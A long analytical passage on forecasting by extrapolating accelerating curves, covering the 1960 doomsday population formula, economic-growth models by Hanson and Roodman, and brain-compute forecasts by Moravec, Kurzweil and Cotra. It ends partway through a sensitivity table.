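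The original forecast missed by far more than its margins allowed. Even with all three constants set at whichever end of their margins gives the fewest people in 2020, the formula gives 13.4 billion, while the actual population was 7.8 billion. Almost all of the error arose because population stopped following a hyperbola. The margins left out that possibility, since they described only how tightly the old estimates constrained the curve.

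### What the demographers replied

*Science* printed letters from mathematicians and demographers who called the work "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd", according to SciTechDaily. In 1962 Harold Dorn wrote in the journal that events would prove the forecast wrong in record time, according to The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026).

One of the demographers' objections was that a population's doubling time could never fall below the nine months of a pregnancy. They were right, so the formula must fail before its blow-up date. But the formula's doubling time doesn't drop to nine months until the spring of 2025, when it gives about 120 billion people. It reaches a more realistic limit in 2002, when it starts to require the whole world to grow by more than 4% a year. Few countries have sustained much more than that from births alone. Even this limit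 would have given a forecaster in 1960 no reason to doubt the formula's figures for 1975 or 1990.

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot stood by their mathematics. Their 1962 reply contrasted "projections" with "forecasts" in its title. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists this and the rest of the exchange that followed in *Science*. In 1975 James Serrin asked "Is Doomsday on Target?", and in 1987 Umpleby reported that world population was "Still Ahead of Schedule".

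SciTechDaily says the formula beat most demographers' projections through the 1970s and 1980s, and TechSpot says conventional forecasts were repeatedly too low in the 1960s and 1970s. Dorn was right that the formula would fail, but he expected it to fail sooner than it did. The critics knew that growth had to slow but had no good way to say when. Anyone fitting a sigmoid with an unknown ceiling has the same problem. A forecaster could have relied on the formula for 30 years, but after 60 its error was growing without limit.

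### More people, more ideas, more people

Von Foerster's paper offered cooperation as a plausible reason for faster growth but did not explain how cooperation would produce it. The economist Michael Kremer explained the curve more fully in 1993. A simplified version of his model has two steps.

The first comes from the economist Thomas Malthus. For most of history, when people learned to produce more food, they had more surviving children, until income per person fell back to near subsistence. The population the world could support therefore rose in proportion to technology. If technology improved by 10%, there would eventually be about 10% more people, each about as poor as before.

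The second step is to assume that each person has the same small chance of inventing something, so twice as many people produce twice as many inventions. Using an invention doesn't use it up, so a larger population doesn't leave less of it for each person. Technology's percentage growth rate is therefore proportional to population.

Together the steps give N′ = gN², with g a constant, which is essentially the equation that von Foerster and his co-authors had fitted.

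Yakovenko reaches almost the same equation by a similar route. He uses F to represent knowledge, technology, infrastructure and living standards. F raises the growth rate of the population, and people raise the growth rate of F. His two equations imply that the growth rate of the population N equals a constant plus a term proportional to N. Growth is nearly exponential while N is small and the constant dominates, then becomes hyperbolic once N is large and the second term dominates.

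The mechanism failed because greater wealth stopped leading to more births. As people grew richer and child mortality fell, couples chose smaller families, even though they could have fed larger ones. Demographers call the shift from high to low death and birth rates the demographic transition. At first it sped up growth, because deaths fell before births did, which helps to explain why population exceeded the formula's predictions in the 1960s. Births then fell too, and by the 1980s, TechSpot notes, fertility in developed countries was below the level that replaces the population, and the transition was speeding up elsewhere. SciTechDaily puts today's global birth rate at slightly less than half that of 1960. Without a peoplo-stat, the rate has fallen by roughly as much as the paper had called for.

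Kremer's evidence covered roughly a million years and supported a positive relation between population size and growth rate. Adding United Nations figures up to 2023 weakens that relation, according to TechSpot. The new figures cover a tiny part of the timeline but strongly affect the result because they include by far the largest populations. The oldest figures are uncertain, since they rest on sparse archaeology and on assumptions about how many people a given technology could feed.

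The hyperbola depends on a loop in which more people produce more ideas and more ideas produce more people. The second link plainly doesn't hold in the modern world, and without it there is no reason for the hyperbola to continue. The first may still hold, because it didn't cause the slowdown. If AI systems could do research, money could buy more of them, their ideas could make more money, and the loop would close again without anyone having more children. A forecaster can't learn from a population curve whether or when that will happen.

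### A second hyperbola, aimed at 2030

Yakovenko refitted the curve in 2025 with data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He plotted 1/N, where N is the population. For a hyperbola, 1/N equals the time left divided by a constant, so the points fall on a straight line that reaches zero when N becomes infinite. His line for 1700 to 2000 reaches zero in 2030, about three years after the date predicted in 1960.

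Unlike the 1960 authors, he thinks the hyperbola applies only after 1700. He finds that population grew nearly exponentially from 10,000 to 3000 BCE, taking 2,800 years to multiply by about 2.7. A slowly accelerating curve fits the period from then until about 1700, when growth suddenly became about four times faster. He attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels.

This undermines the story about Charlemagne. Yakovenko's curve for the years before 1700 reaches infinity in 3130. A medieval forecaster who fitted it perfectly would have predicted a date more than a thousand years after 2026, because the data contained no sign that growth would shift to a faster curve. If the older curve had continued, about 0.8 billion people would be alive today.

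Yakovenko says the population left the hyperbola after 2000, when the points rise above his line. But with his own constants, the hyperbola gives 8.5 billion people for 2000, when the actual population was 6.1 billion, which suggests an earlier departure. The gap is hard to see because his graph plots 1/N, where N is the population, and this squeezes large populations into a thin strip at the bottom. The gap in 2000 is less than 3% of the height of the points for 1700. For November 2026, the hyperbola gives about 84 billion people.

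To describe the bend, he uses a formula from physics that turns the infinite spike into a smooth, symmetrical peak. He expects a bend because a hyperbola's growth time shrinks along with the time left before the spike, and society can't keep changing ever faster once that growth time is comparable to a human life. The fitted peak has a shortest growth time of 64 years, which he takes as support. The match is suggestive, but one number of about the right size is a weak test.

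The date of the peak also depends partly on its assumed shape, so a different shape could give a different year. Yakovenko explains that blow-up dates of 2040 and 2050 fit the data up to 2000 decently, but his rounded peak then can't match the later points. It matches them only with an earlier blow-up date, such as 2030.

Yakovenko's formula puts the maximum at 8.23 billion people in 2030, and then a fall to 5.82 billion by 2062. By November 2026, less than two years after publication, the population had already passed that maximum, at about 8.3 billion and still rising. He had allowed that the decline might come a decade or two late without changing his main findings, but the height of the peak was also part of his forecast. The United Nations projects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, as Mediafax notes.

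### A Tuesday in 2034

In February 2026 Cam Pedersen applied the same kind of curve to AI in a half-joking blog post, *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*. He called the exercise "unhinged" and dated the singularity to 18 July 2034, giving the time to the millisecond and including a countdown.

Pedersen chose five series:

- scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge for language models
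- the amount of text that a dollar buys from a model
- the time between major model releases
- the share of code written with the AI assistant Copilot
- the number of research papers in the previous 12 months about "emergent" behaviour, meaning abilities that appear unexpectedly as models grow

He fitted y = k/(t₀ − t) + c to each series, where k and c could differ between series. He first looked for a single blow-up date, t₀, that fit all five series. For each candidate date, the computer found the best k and c and measured the remaining error. The error kept shrinking as the date moved further into the future, so the best date was always the latest one he let the computer try. This happened because a hyperbola with a very distant blow-up is almost a straight line over a few years of data, and straight lines fitted most of the series well. A joint fit like this can return 2050 or 2500, depending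 on where the search stops.

He then tested each series separately. Only the count of papers on emergence had a finite best-fitting date, so he took the date from that series alone. When a reader found three wrong MMLU scores, he corrected them and reran the fit, and the date stayed the same to the millisecond. The Copilot series had only two data points, and a curve with two adjustable constants can pass exactly through both whatever date is chosen.

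Pedersen admits all this and jokes, with a serious point, that machines are improving at a constant rate while human excitement about them is accelerating. The claim about excitement fits his data fairly well, but the claim about machines doesn't follow from them. He took the logarithm of the text-per-dollar figures before fitting them, so a straight line there means exponential growth. MMLU scores can't exceed 100%, so they couldn't have followed a hyperbola to infinity however fast the models improved.

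Even the one finite date is weaker evidence of hyperbolic growth than it looks. An exponential series that doubles every two years could have the values 1, 2 and 4 in years 0, 2 and 4. The curve 24/(8 − t) − 2, where t is the year, passes exactly through all three points but reaches infinity in year 8. Fitting Pedersen's formula to an exponential therefore produces a blow-up date, even though an exponential never reaches infinity in finite time. His test could distinguish a curved series from a straight line, but to claim that the paper count was hyperbolic, he would also have had to show that an exponential fitted it worse.

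## Extrapolating the growth of the world economy

World population stopped growing hyperbolically when richer couples began having fewer children, but the economy kept growing. Gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, may therefore be a better guide than population to how fast people can innovate. Several researchers have used its long record to estimate when another change in growth as large as the industrial revolution might occur.

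### Hanson's three eras

The economist Robin Hanson thinks the world economy has gone through a few long eras of exponential growth, each far faster than the one before. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), he fitted a curve with three such eras to 54 estimates of world output going back two million years.

| Era | Began to dominate | Doubling time | Doublings of output |
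|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 2 million BCE | 224,000 years | 8.9 |
| Farming | 4856 BCE | 909 years | 7.6 |
| Industry | 2020 | 6.3 years | more than 9.2 by 2000 |

The date for industry looks odd because the model treats the industrial revolution as a very slow transition. In 2000 the economy was still doubling about every 15 years, and the new way of growing would not overtake the old one until 2020. One simple explanation for the eras is that the economy can switch to a faster way of growing only when it reaches a certain size or level of technology.

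To estimate the next era's doubling time, Hanson assumed that the new era would speed up growth about as much as earlier ones had. Farming grew roughly 250 times faster than hunting, and industry about 145 times faster than farming. He also compared the hunting economy with the largest animal brains, which had doubled in size every 34 million years. The hunting economy grew about 150 times faster. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by these ratios gives 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. The three estimates are close, but three is a tiny sample, and one of them compares an economy with brains. In the paper's final version, from December 2000, Hanson wrote that the record "weakly suggests" a new era within the next century, with a doubling time measured in days.

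Hanson's dates are much less consistent. If the industrial era multiplies output by as much as farming or hunting did, the next era should have begun in 1976 or 1996. If it lasts for as many doublings as brain growth did, the next era begins in 2072. He also tried another way of counting doublings and a version of the model with four exponentials. His sample dates range from 1963 to 2162, and three of them had passed before he published.

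He then refitted both versions to the data up to 1900. The version with four exponentials predicted 35-fold growth in output by 2000, and the actual growth was 37-fold. The three-era version, which he prefers, predicted only 22-fold growth because it put the industrial transition around 2060. Its doubling time for industry, 6.4 years, hardly differed from the later estimate. Hanson concluded that the method estimates growth rates more reliably than dates.

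In a 2008 popular article for IEEE Spectrum, *Economics Of The Singularity*, he argued that machines able to replace human labour are the most likely cause of a new era. Wages make up about two thirds of income in rich countries, while an improvement in any single industry would have too small an effect. He wrote that growth would speed up 60 to 250 times and the economy would double in a week to a month. But dividing his starting doubling time of 15 years by those ratios gives three weeks to three months.

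### Roodman's hyperbola with random shocks

David Roodman, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, returned to the hyperbola. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, used a model that he summarizes informally as

growth rate = s × Y^B + δ + random shock,

where Y is world output and s and δ are constants. B sets how strongly growth speeds up as the economy gets larger, and any value above zero allows a blow-up. His preferred fit, to data from 10,000 BCE to 2019, gives a B of 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46%.

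In the 1960 population formula, a departure from the curve has no effect on what comes later. In the model from *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), a plague that shrinks the economy also slows its later growth, while an early invention brings forward the inventions that build on it. The paper shows twenty simulated histories that all start from the real output of 10,000 BCE. One explodes by 3000 BCE, and others still haven't exploded by 5000 CE.

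Roodman hoped the shocks would also make infinite output avoidable, since an unlucky economy might never take off. But starting from actual output in 2019, the model gives only about a 1 in 10^69 chance that output never explodes. The median blow-up date is 2047, with a 95% confidence range of 16 years either side. That range describes the uncertainty in the median, not the spread of dates across simulated histories, and it assumes the equation is right. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, a post by one of Roodman's colleagues, puts the forecast in a form that people could check, as a 50% chance that annual growth reaches 30% by 2043.

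The median depends heavily on the data.

| Data | Median blow-up date |
|---|---|
| Output since 1 million BCE, yearly figures after 1950 | 2060 |
| The same, with one figure per decade after 1950 | 2041 |
| Output since 10,000 BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 (preferred) | 2047 |
| The preferred series, stopping in 2000 | 2031 |
| An older output series, 10,000 BCE to 2000 | 2022 |
| Population since 10,000 BCE | 2175 |

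The last of the output dates, 2022, has already passed. The preferred series is more worrying for anyone who wants to use the model to predict a date. Fitting the model to that series in 2000 would have given a date 31 years away, and after 19 more years of data the date was still 28 years away.

Because the model gives probabilities, Roodman could test it against history. For each date, he fitted it to the earlier data only, simulated 10,000 continuations and checked where actual output fell among them. If the model were right, actual output would be spread evenly across the percentiles. Instead, growth during the industrial revolution was faster than the model predicted, with output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 above the 90th percentile. Recent growth has been slower than predicted, and the four most recent figures, from 1990 on, all fell in the low percentiles.

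A rough calculation shows how far growth fell short. Without the shocks, the years left before the blow-up equal 1/(B × growth rate). For a blow-up in 2047, the world economy would have needed to grow about 6.5% a year in 2019. Output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is only about 3.7% a year. At that rate, the formula puts the blow-up about 50 years away, around 2069, which is outside Roodman's range. Total output was still close to his curve in 2019, but world population was just as close to the 1960 curve in 1990.

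Roodman interprets the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest, and that it could either explode or collapse. He doesn't expect infinite output. In a related model with several inputs, he added a stock of natural resources that economic activity depletes. As the explosion approached, resources plummeted and output fell to zero.

### Oscillations that quicken towards 2052

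Johansen and Sornette, whose revised date for the population hyperbola was 2052, looked for more information in the ups and downs around the curve. In their formula, a quantity at time t equals

a + (T − t)^z × [b + c × cos(ω ln(T − t) + θ)],

where T is the critical date and the other letters are constants. The first part is a hyperbola-like curve. The cosine adds waves that get shorter as T approaches, because it depends on the logarithm of the time left. In their population fits, each wave is about 2.8 times shorter than the one before. A wave that peaks 280 years before the critical date therefore peaks again 100 years before it, then 36, then 13. If the waves are real, their spacing helps to locate the date.

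The formula fits the population data about four times more closely than a curve without waves, but it has three more constants to adjust. Johansen and Sornette tested it on eight versions of the series, made by adding or removing a few points at either end. Seven gave dates within about ten years of 2052. The eighth, the one that left out the most recent data, stopped in 1970 and gave a markedly different date. Even with the full series, a second solution gave a date of 2079.

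They found further support by fitting a more elaborate version of the formula to the Dow Jones share index, extended back to 1790, which gave a date of 2053. They had discarded most of the candidate fits, partly by requiring the formula's waves to resemble those before earlier market crashes. The match in date is still interesting, but population, output and share prices influence one another, so they aren't three independent pieces of evidence.

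Market crashes offer a better test because they recur. Johansen and Sornette list about thirty crashes and sharp corrections that they say fit the same kind of formula, including Wall Street in 1929 and 1987 and the Nasdaq in 2000. The pattern builds up over one to eight years, so a forecaster can try the formula again within a decade. A fair test would also count the times the pattern appeared and no crash followed, which a list of crashes leaves out.

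The Dow fit also put the index at 36,000 to 40,000 in 2018–2020 and at 100,000 in 2026. The Dow ended 2020 at about 30,600 and first closed above 40,000 in May 2024, so the first forecast was several years early. To reach 100,000 in 2026, the index would have had to grow to two and a half times its May 2024 level in less than three years. The authors had warned that extrapolation close to the critical date deserved a "hand-full of salt".

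### Whether growth is already accelerating

The economist William Nordhaus looked in economic data for signs of an approaching singularity, by which he meant a large acceleration of growth, whether or not it ever reached infinity. Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, reports that Nordhaus ran several such tests in a 2015 paper and that they tended to show the singularity was not near.

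Other evidence also points to steady growth. Output per person in the United States has grown remarkably steadily since 1820, by an average of 1.7% a year, according to Roodman. Hanson's article for IEEE Spectrum found that world growth was fairly steady from 1950 to 2003, with little evidence of a recent acceleration.

This is evidence against Roodman's curve, which requires growth to have sped up already, and somewhat weaker evidence against Hanson's three-era model. The constants of Hanson's model imply that output should have grown about 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019 as the industrial transition continued, but it only doubled. The series he used includes an allowance for better and more varied goods. A similar allowance after 2000 would raise the actual growth only to about 2.3-fold.

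Steady growth is much weaker evidence about whether Hanson's next era is coming. In one of Hanson's illustrations, the new era first becomes noticeable in 2041, when it raises the growth rate by 6%, for example from 5% to 5.3%. The year before, the effect is under 0.4%. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than it had from two million BCE to 2040. Tests of national statistics could therefore find no sign of the new era until a year or two before the event.

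Hanson suggests looking for a small part of the economy that already grows as fast as the whole economy would in the next era. The number of scientific journals, for example, has doubled about every 15 years since about 1750, when world output took around a century to double. The whole economy later reached a similar pace. He mentions computer hardware as a possible example for the next era, but when he wrote, hardware was doubling every one to two years, far more slowly than an economy that doubles every two weeks.

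### How much of the ancient record is guesswork

Estimates of output before about 1500 come mostly from multiplying two uncertain numbers, population and income per person. Roodman's figure for 10,000 BCE is $1.6 billion, which is 4 million people times $400, an estimate of subsistence income. For the years since 1 CE he relies on the economic historian Angus Maddison, who gives only three world figures for income before 1600. Roodman fills the gaps by assuming that income rose and fell with population. As he admits, this makes average income drop slightly between 1300 and 1400, although historians think it rose in Europe after the Black Death.

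Population estimates are hardly more reliable. One widely used database puts the uncertainty at 25% either way for 1700, 75% for 1 CE and 100% for 10,000 BCE. Published estimates rarely differ by more than 30%, though this is partly because authors have copied and adjusted one another's figures.

Hanson's hunting era depends on just two population estimates before 10,000 BCE. One, half a million people, comes from a 1984 paper by Kenneth Weiss. Roodman multiplied the paper's figures for inhabited area and population density and got 9.65 million. When Roodman wrote to him, Weiss readily assumed that the paper contained an error. If the area and density are right, there were more people at that earlier date than in 10,000 BCE, and the hunting era wasn't a period of steady growth.

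The more serious objection is circularity. The economic historian Brad De Long, whose series Hanson used, inferred ancient incomes from population growth, using a relationship he had found in data from the early nineteenth century to the Second World War. His method implied that income per person rose by about a fifth between 1 CE and 1000 CE, whereas Maddison later estimated that it fell slightly. Johansen and Sornette also concede that population figures for past centuries all come from some kind of statistical model. When income per person barely changes, ancient output is nearly proportional to population, so a hyperbola in one series only weakly confirms a hyperbola in the other.

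Roodman replies that even large errors would change his result little. He gives the oldest figures about a third of the weight of modern ones. When he cut the earliest output figures by almost two thirds, with smaller cuts for later dates, the median date moved from 2047 to 2050. When he raised them by similar factors, it moved to 2043. However, these checks shift all the early figures in the same direction, so they don't show what would happen if the estimates were too high in one millennium and too low in the next.

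The data are good enough to show that growth accelerated. If output had always doubled every 19 years, as it did after 2000, the whole world would have produced about half a cent's worth of goods in the year 1000. But much of the evidence for a smooth rather than sudden acceleration comes from centuries for which the figures are partly invented.

### Steady acceleration or a few jumps

Better figures might not settle whether growth has followed a hyperbola or a series of exponentials, because there has been only one industrial revolution. In a hyperbolic model, it is an ordinary stretch of a curve that was always steepening, while in Hanson's model it is a switch from one exponential to another. Hanson's three-era curve misses the data by 1.7% on average, against 10% for his best hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. However, his curve has an advantage in this comparison because it has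 eight adjustable constants, while a simple hyperbola has two or three.

Extrapolating from different periods gives very different dates for the singularity. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* applies an accelerating formula to several periods. Growth from about 0 to 500 CE implies a singularity between 1700 and 2000, growth over the next five centuries implies one around 2100, and growth from 1300 to 1950 implies one in the late twentieth century. If growth had followed a single smooth acceleration, each period should give roughly the same date.

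Roodman accepts that his percentile test suggests a break in the nineteenth century. But he points out that on a graph with suitable scales, the agricultural and industrial revolutions look like ripples on a straight line, and that calling each one a complete break adds assumptions that may not be needed to explain the data. He also argues that in standard growth models, steady growth is almost impossible if output feeds back into every input, including technology, because growth then either dies away or accelerates. Economists get a constant rate by assuming that some input grows steadily for reasons outside the model. On this view, growth over the last two centuries needs more explaining than the acceleration that preceded it.

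Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, attributes the earlier acceleration of growth to a feedback loop between population and ideas, and the end of that acceleration to the demographic transition, which broke the loop. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* adds that if ideas get harder to find, even steady growth requires an exponentially growing population, so it isn't surprising that growth hasn't sped up since 1880. Roodman had noted that population growth in the United States fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s while income per person kept rising at about the same pace, which is difficult for population-based explanations to account for. Davidson's account is consistent with this if the number of researchers, in America and elsewhere, grew faster than the American population.

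In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson proposes a way to test his view against the forager era. If he is right, foragers' capacities grew at a fairly smooth rate throughout the era, apart from temporary disasters. If growth instead accelerated steadily, it would have been faster near the end of the era than at the beginning. Archaeologists would need much better data to tell which pattern occurred.

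Recent work by economists questions whether growth is even exponential. *Is Growth Additive* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) finds strong evidence across countries and periods that total factor productivity, which measures how much an economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital, rises by roughly equal amounts, not equal percentages. If productivity stands at 100 and gains 2 points a year, it grows by 2% now but by only 1% once it reaches 200. The paper also finds that professional forecasts match this additive pattern better than an exponential one.

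Linear productivity growth is even further from a blow-up than exponential growth is. It doesn't rule out acceleration in total output, which also depends on how fast labour and capital grow. The slope of the line has also changed. Philippon (2023) found in *Additive Growth* that the yearly gains in productivity became larger around 1650, 1830 and 1930. If growth does proceed by rare jumps like these, a forecaster can't use the straight stretch before a jump to predict when it will come.

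## Computing power measured against the brain

Another group of forecasters tries to predict when machines will match people, which the curves for population and output don't show. They estimate how much computation a human brain performs, then extend the trend in computing power to find when it will reach that level.

If C is the computing power available now, R the power required to match the brain and D the doubling time in years, computing power will reach R after D × log₂(R/C) years. A 1,000-fold gap takes about ten doublings, or 20 years if each takes two years. At that rate, if the estimate of R is ten times too low, the date slips by 3.3 doublings, or about seven years, regardless of the size of the gap. An error of a quarter in D changes the wait by a quarter, so over a long forecast an error in D can shift the date more than an error in R.

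### Moravec's retina

The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the brain's computing power from the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye, because he knew how much computing a robot needed for similar processing. In a 1998 article, *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?*, he estimated that the retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second. The brain is roughly 100,000 times larger than the retina, which gives about 10^14 instructions a second for the whole brain. His 1988 book *Mind Children* had put the figure at 10^13.

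In 1988 Hans Moravec expected a $10 million supercomputer to match the brain's computing power by 2010 and a $1,000 computer to do so by 2030. In 1998 he raised his estimate of the brain's computing power and expected cheap machines to reach it in the 2020s.

The hardware arrived earlier than Moravec had predicted. In 2003 Virginia Tech built a supercomputer from 1,100 Apple desktops for about $5 million, and it ran at 10^13 arithmetic operations a second. Sony's PlayStation 5, a games console that sold for $500 in 2020, has about the same peak speed. A graphics chip's operations aren't quite equivalent to Moravec's instructions, but his extrapolation of hardware was good. Even so, no computer in 2003 or 2010 had anything like human intelligence.

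He left out training, among other things. An adult brain has been learning for decades, while a computer of the same speed starts with none of that learning. Developers of neural networks have to supply it through training, which takes far more computation than running the finished model for a few minutes.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

The inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations a second. His 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* rounds this to 10^16.

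His "law of accelerating returns" holds that people use each generation of technology to design the next, so progress speeds up. In a 2001 essay of that name, he wrote that the computing power a dollar buys had doubled every three years until 1950, every two years until the mid-1960s, and every year by the time of writing. He fitted a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. Such a curve never becomes infinite at a finite date, so he had to choose thresholds to get dates from it.

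Kurzweil predicted that in 2029 AI would match people and pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation alone. He dated the singularity to 2045 by projecting computing capacity. By then he expected $1,000 to buy 10^26 calculations a second and the world to spend about a trillion dollars a year on computing, which would add 10^35 calculations a second of capacity that year. Ten billion human brains at 10^16 calculations a second each total 10^26, so the machines built that year would have a billion times the capacity of all human brains. He chose the billionfold threshold himself, and the curve has no special feature at 2045. He kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024).

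### Fits, milestones and causes

The physicist Theodore Modis, whose data Kurzweil had used, criticized the book in *The Singularity Myth* (2006). He objected first to R², which Kurzweil printed beside his exponential fits. Modis drew a line with an R² of 1.000 that plainly misses the trend in the data. A high R² shows that the curve and the data rise together, but many wrong curves also rise with the data. An exponential fitted to the first twelve years of the sigmoid tabulated earlier would have an R² above 0.99.

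One of Kurzweil's best-known charts plots milestones in the history of life and technology. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each milestone happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one, both on logarithmic scales. The points fall near a straight line that runs down towards the present. Kurzweil said that 15 independent sources supported the pattern.

Fourteen of Kurzweil's fifteen sources came from Modis, who explained how weak they were. One list was his own guesses, and another had reached him without dates, which he filled in himself. The other twelve had heavily influenced both. One source was an assignment a biology professor had posted online for a class. Only one list, the astronomer Carl Sagan's cosmic calendar, covered the whole period with dates. The fifteenth source was an average Modis had calculated from thirteen of the others.

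Independent lists could still share a bias, since people remember recent events in more detail than distant ones. If someone picks milestones from 1,000, 500, 250 and 125 years ago, and so on, each gap is half the time that remained, so the points lie exactly on a straight line. They also trace a hyperbola whose blow-up date is the day the list was made. A scholar in 1500 who chose events the same way would have found history accelerating towards 1500.

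Modis's main objection was that natural growth follows a sigmoid, not an exponential. Kurzweil accepted that his curves would eventually level off but thought this was very far off. Modis tried to estimate when it would happen. Kurzweil had also written that many technologies were near the "knee" of their curves, where growth starts to look explosive. Modis pointed out that an exponential has no knee, because the apparent knee moves when the graph is redrawn with a different vertical scale.

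He then used the knee anyway, judging when the growth of world population, US oil production and transistor counts had begun to look explosive. Each was then at 3% to 28% of its expected ceiling, so he concluded that growth after a knee is less than a hundredfold. If computing reached its knee in 2045, supercomputer speeds would level off at around 10^25 operations a second, while Kurzweil forecast 10^50 and beyond.

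This estimate depends on the same subjective judgement that Modis had just criticized. One of his ceilings, nine billion people, is also well below the peak that the United Nations now projects. When he projected the next milestone, the exponential gave 2008 and his sigmoid gave 2033. He considered these dates in good agreement, given how crude the methods were. He was right that the exponentials must end, but his way of dating the end was no more reliable than Kurzweil's way of dating the singularity.

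The philosopher Alfred Nordmann asked in *Singular Simplicity* (2008) what would cause the trends to continue. He noted that Moore's law held partly because the chip industry adopted it as a plan and spent heavily to meet it. Nobody was doing the same for neuroscience or medicine, yet enthusiasts expected the same growth in both. One of his examples was a device that sends signals directly from the brain to a computer. It could transmit 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 in 2006, and some people expected it to match the speed of speech by 2020.

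People speak at about 150 words a minute, or roughly 6,000 bits a minute at Nordmann's rate of eight bits per letter. An exponential through the two points reaches that rate around 2013, while a straight line takes another six centuries. Nordmann thought the real limit was the concentration that users needed to send each bit. In 2023 two research groups reported brain implants that decoded attempted speech at 62 and 78 words a minute. They got around this limit by recording the brain signals for speech and training neural networks to decode them. No one could have dated that advance from the first two data points.

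Kurzweil answered the claim that every exponential ends by arguing that, although each technology follows an S-curve, a new one takes over as the old one saturates. Since 1900, computing has moved from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, single transistors and then integrated circuits. Several overlapping S-curves, each with a higher ceiling than the last, can add up to something close to an exponential. This explains the record well, because demand for computation gives engineers a reason to look for a replacement, but it doesn't guarantee that the replacement will arrive on time.

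Progress since 2001 has been slower than his essay predicted. He expected $1,000 to buy 2 × 10^16 calculations a second around 2023. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card that cost $1,600 in late 2022, performs about 8 × 10^13 standard arithmetic operations a second, or 5 × 10^13 per $1,000. That is 1/400 of what he forecast. The gap is smaller but still large if we count the less precise arithmetic that AI models can use.

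Kurzweil's date for human-level AI looks much better than his price forecast. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) notes that in about 2000 he was already predicting it for the late 2020s, and many forecasters now give similar dates. In a 2025 experiment, judges who talked with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and a person for five minutes picked the model as the human 73% of the time. Kurzweil's bet on 2029, with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, requires two-hour interviews and is still open. Companies made up for the slower fall in prices by spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a single model, so a win for Kurzweil wouldn't mean that a $1,000 computer had matched the brain on schedule.

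### Cotra's biological anchors

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated how many arithmetic operations (FLOP) it would take to train a transformative model, as well as run one, with the algorithms of 2020, and when a developer could afford them. She put the brain's computing power at about 10^15 operations a second, ten times Moravec's second estimate and a tenth of Kurzweil's. Since nobody knows what corresponds to "training" a brain, she used six possible answers, which she called anchors.

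Her lifetime anchor counts the operations one brain performs from birth to age 32. That is a billion seconds at 10^15 operations a second, or 10^24 in total. She multiplied this total by 1,000 because AI models learn less efficiently than children. OpenAI's GPT-3, for example, was trained on about 100 human lifetimes' worth of text.

The evolution anchor is the total number of operations performed by all animal nervous systems since the first neurons. Cotra assumed that the average ancestor was about as complex as a nematode worm, that 10^21 of them were alive at any time, and that each performed 10,000 operations a second. Over 10^16 seconds, that comes to 10^41 operations. This total excludes the computation needed to simulate the environment in which the animals evolved.

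Three anchors assume a neural network that performs 10^16 operations for every second of human-speed experience. They differ in the "effective horizon", roughly how long a model must act before its developers can tell whether a change has improved it. A prediction of the next word in a sentence takes about a second to check, while a research plan could take months or years. The medium-horizon estimate corresponds to about 10^14 training examples of about eight hours each, or 10^16 × 3 × 10^4 × 10^14 = 3 × 10^34 operations. The genome anchor also uses long horizons but assumes the model needs only as many adjustable parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million.

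The table gives the median for each anchor, as Epoch AI summarized them, with the probability that Cotra assigned to it.

| Anchor | Median training requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, horizon of seconds to minutes | 10^32 | 20% |
| Genome | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, horizon of hours to days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, horizon of weeks to decades | 10^37 | 15% |
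| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than any anchor | not estimated | 10% |

The lifetime median is above 10^27 because Cotra cut the low end off every distribution. The largest training run of 2019, for DeepMind's StarCraft-playing program AlphaStar, used about 10^23 operations and cost around $1 million. Cotra argued that if a little more computation than that had been enough for transformative AI, some company would already have bought it.

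To estimate how much computation developers could afford, she assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025. Spending would then double every two years until it reached 1% of the output of the largest economy. The price of computation would halve every 2.5 years, levelling off after a millionfold improvement, and better algorithms would halve the computation required every two to three years. The combined model gives about an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Its median is 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

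### One parameter changed at a time

A simplified version of this calculation shows which assumptions matter most. The model starts at 4 × 10^17 operations per dollar, so $1 billion buys 4 × 10^26 operations in 2025. If algorithms have doubled in efficiency every 2.5 years since 2020, those operations do as much as 1.6 × 10^27 would have in 2020. After 2025, spending adds 0.5 doublings a year and hardware and algorithms add 0.4 each, or 1.3 in total. Around 2042, spending reaches 1% of US output, and its growth slows to that of the economy, which Cotra put at 3% a year.

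On these assumptions, the medium-horizon anchor is reached in 2044, after 24 doublings. The lifetime anchor is reached in 2027 and the evolution anchor in 2070. These dates are a little early because this version omits Cotra's ceilings on hardware and algorithms. The next table shows how the medium-horizon date changes when one assumption is varied at a time.

| Change | Crossing |
|---|---|
| None | 2044 |
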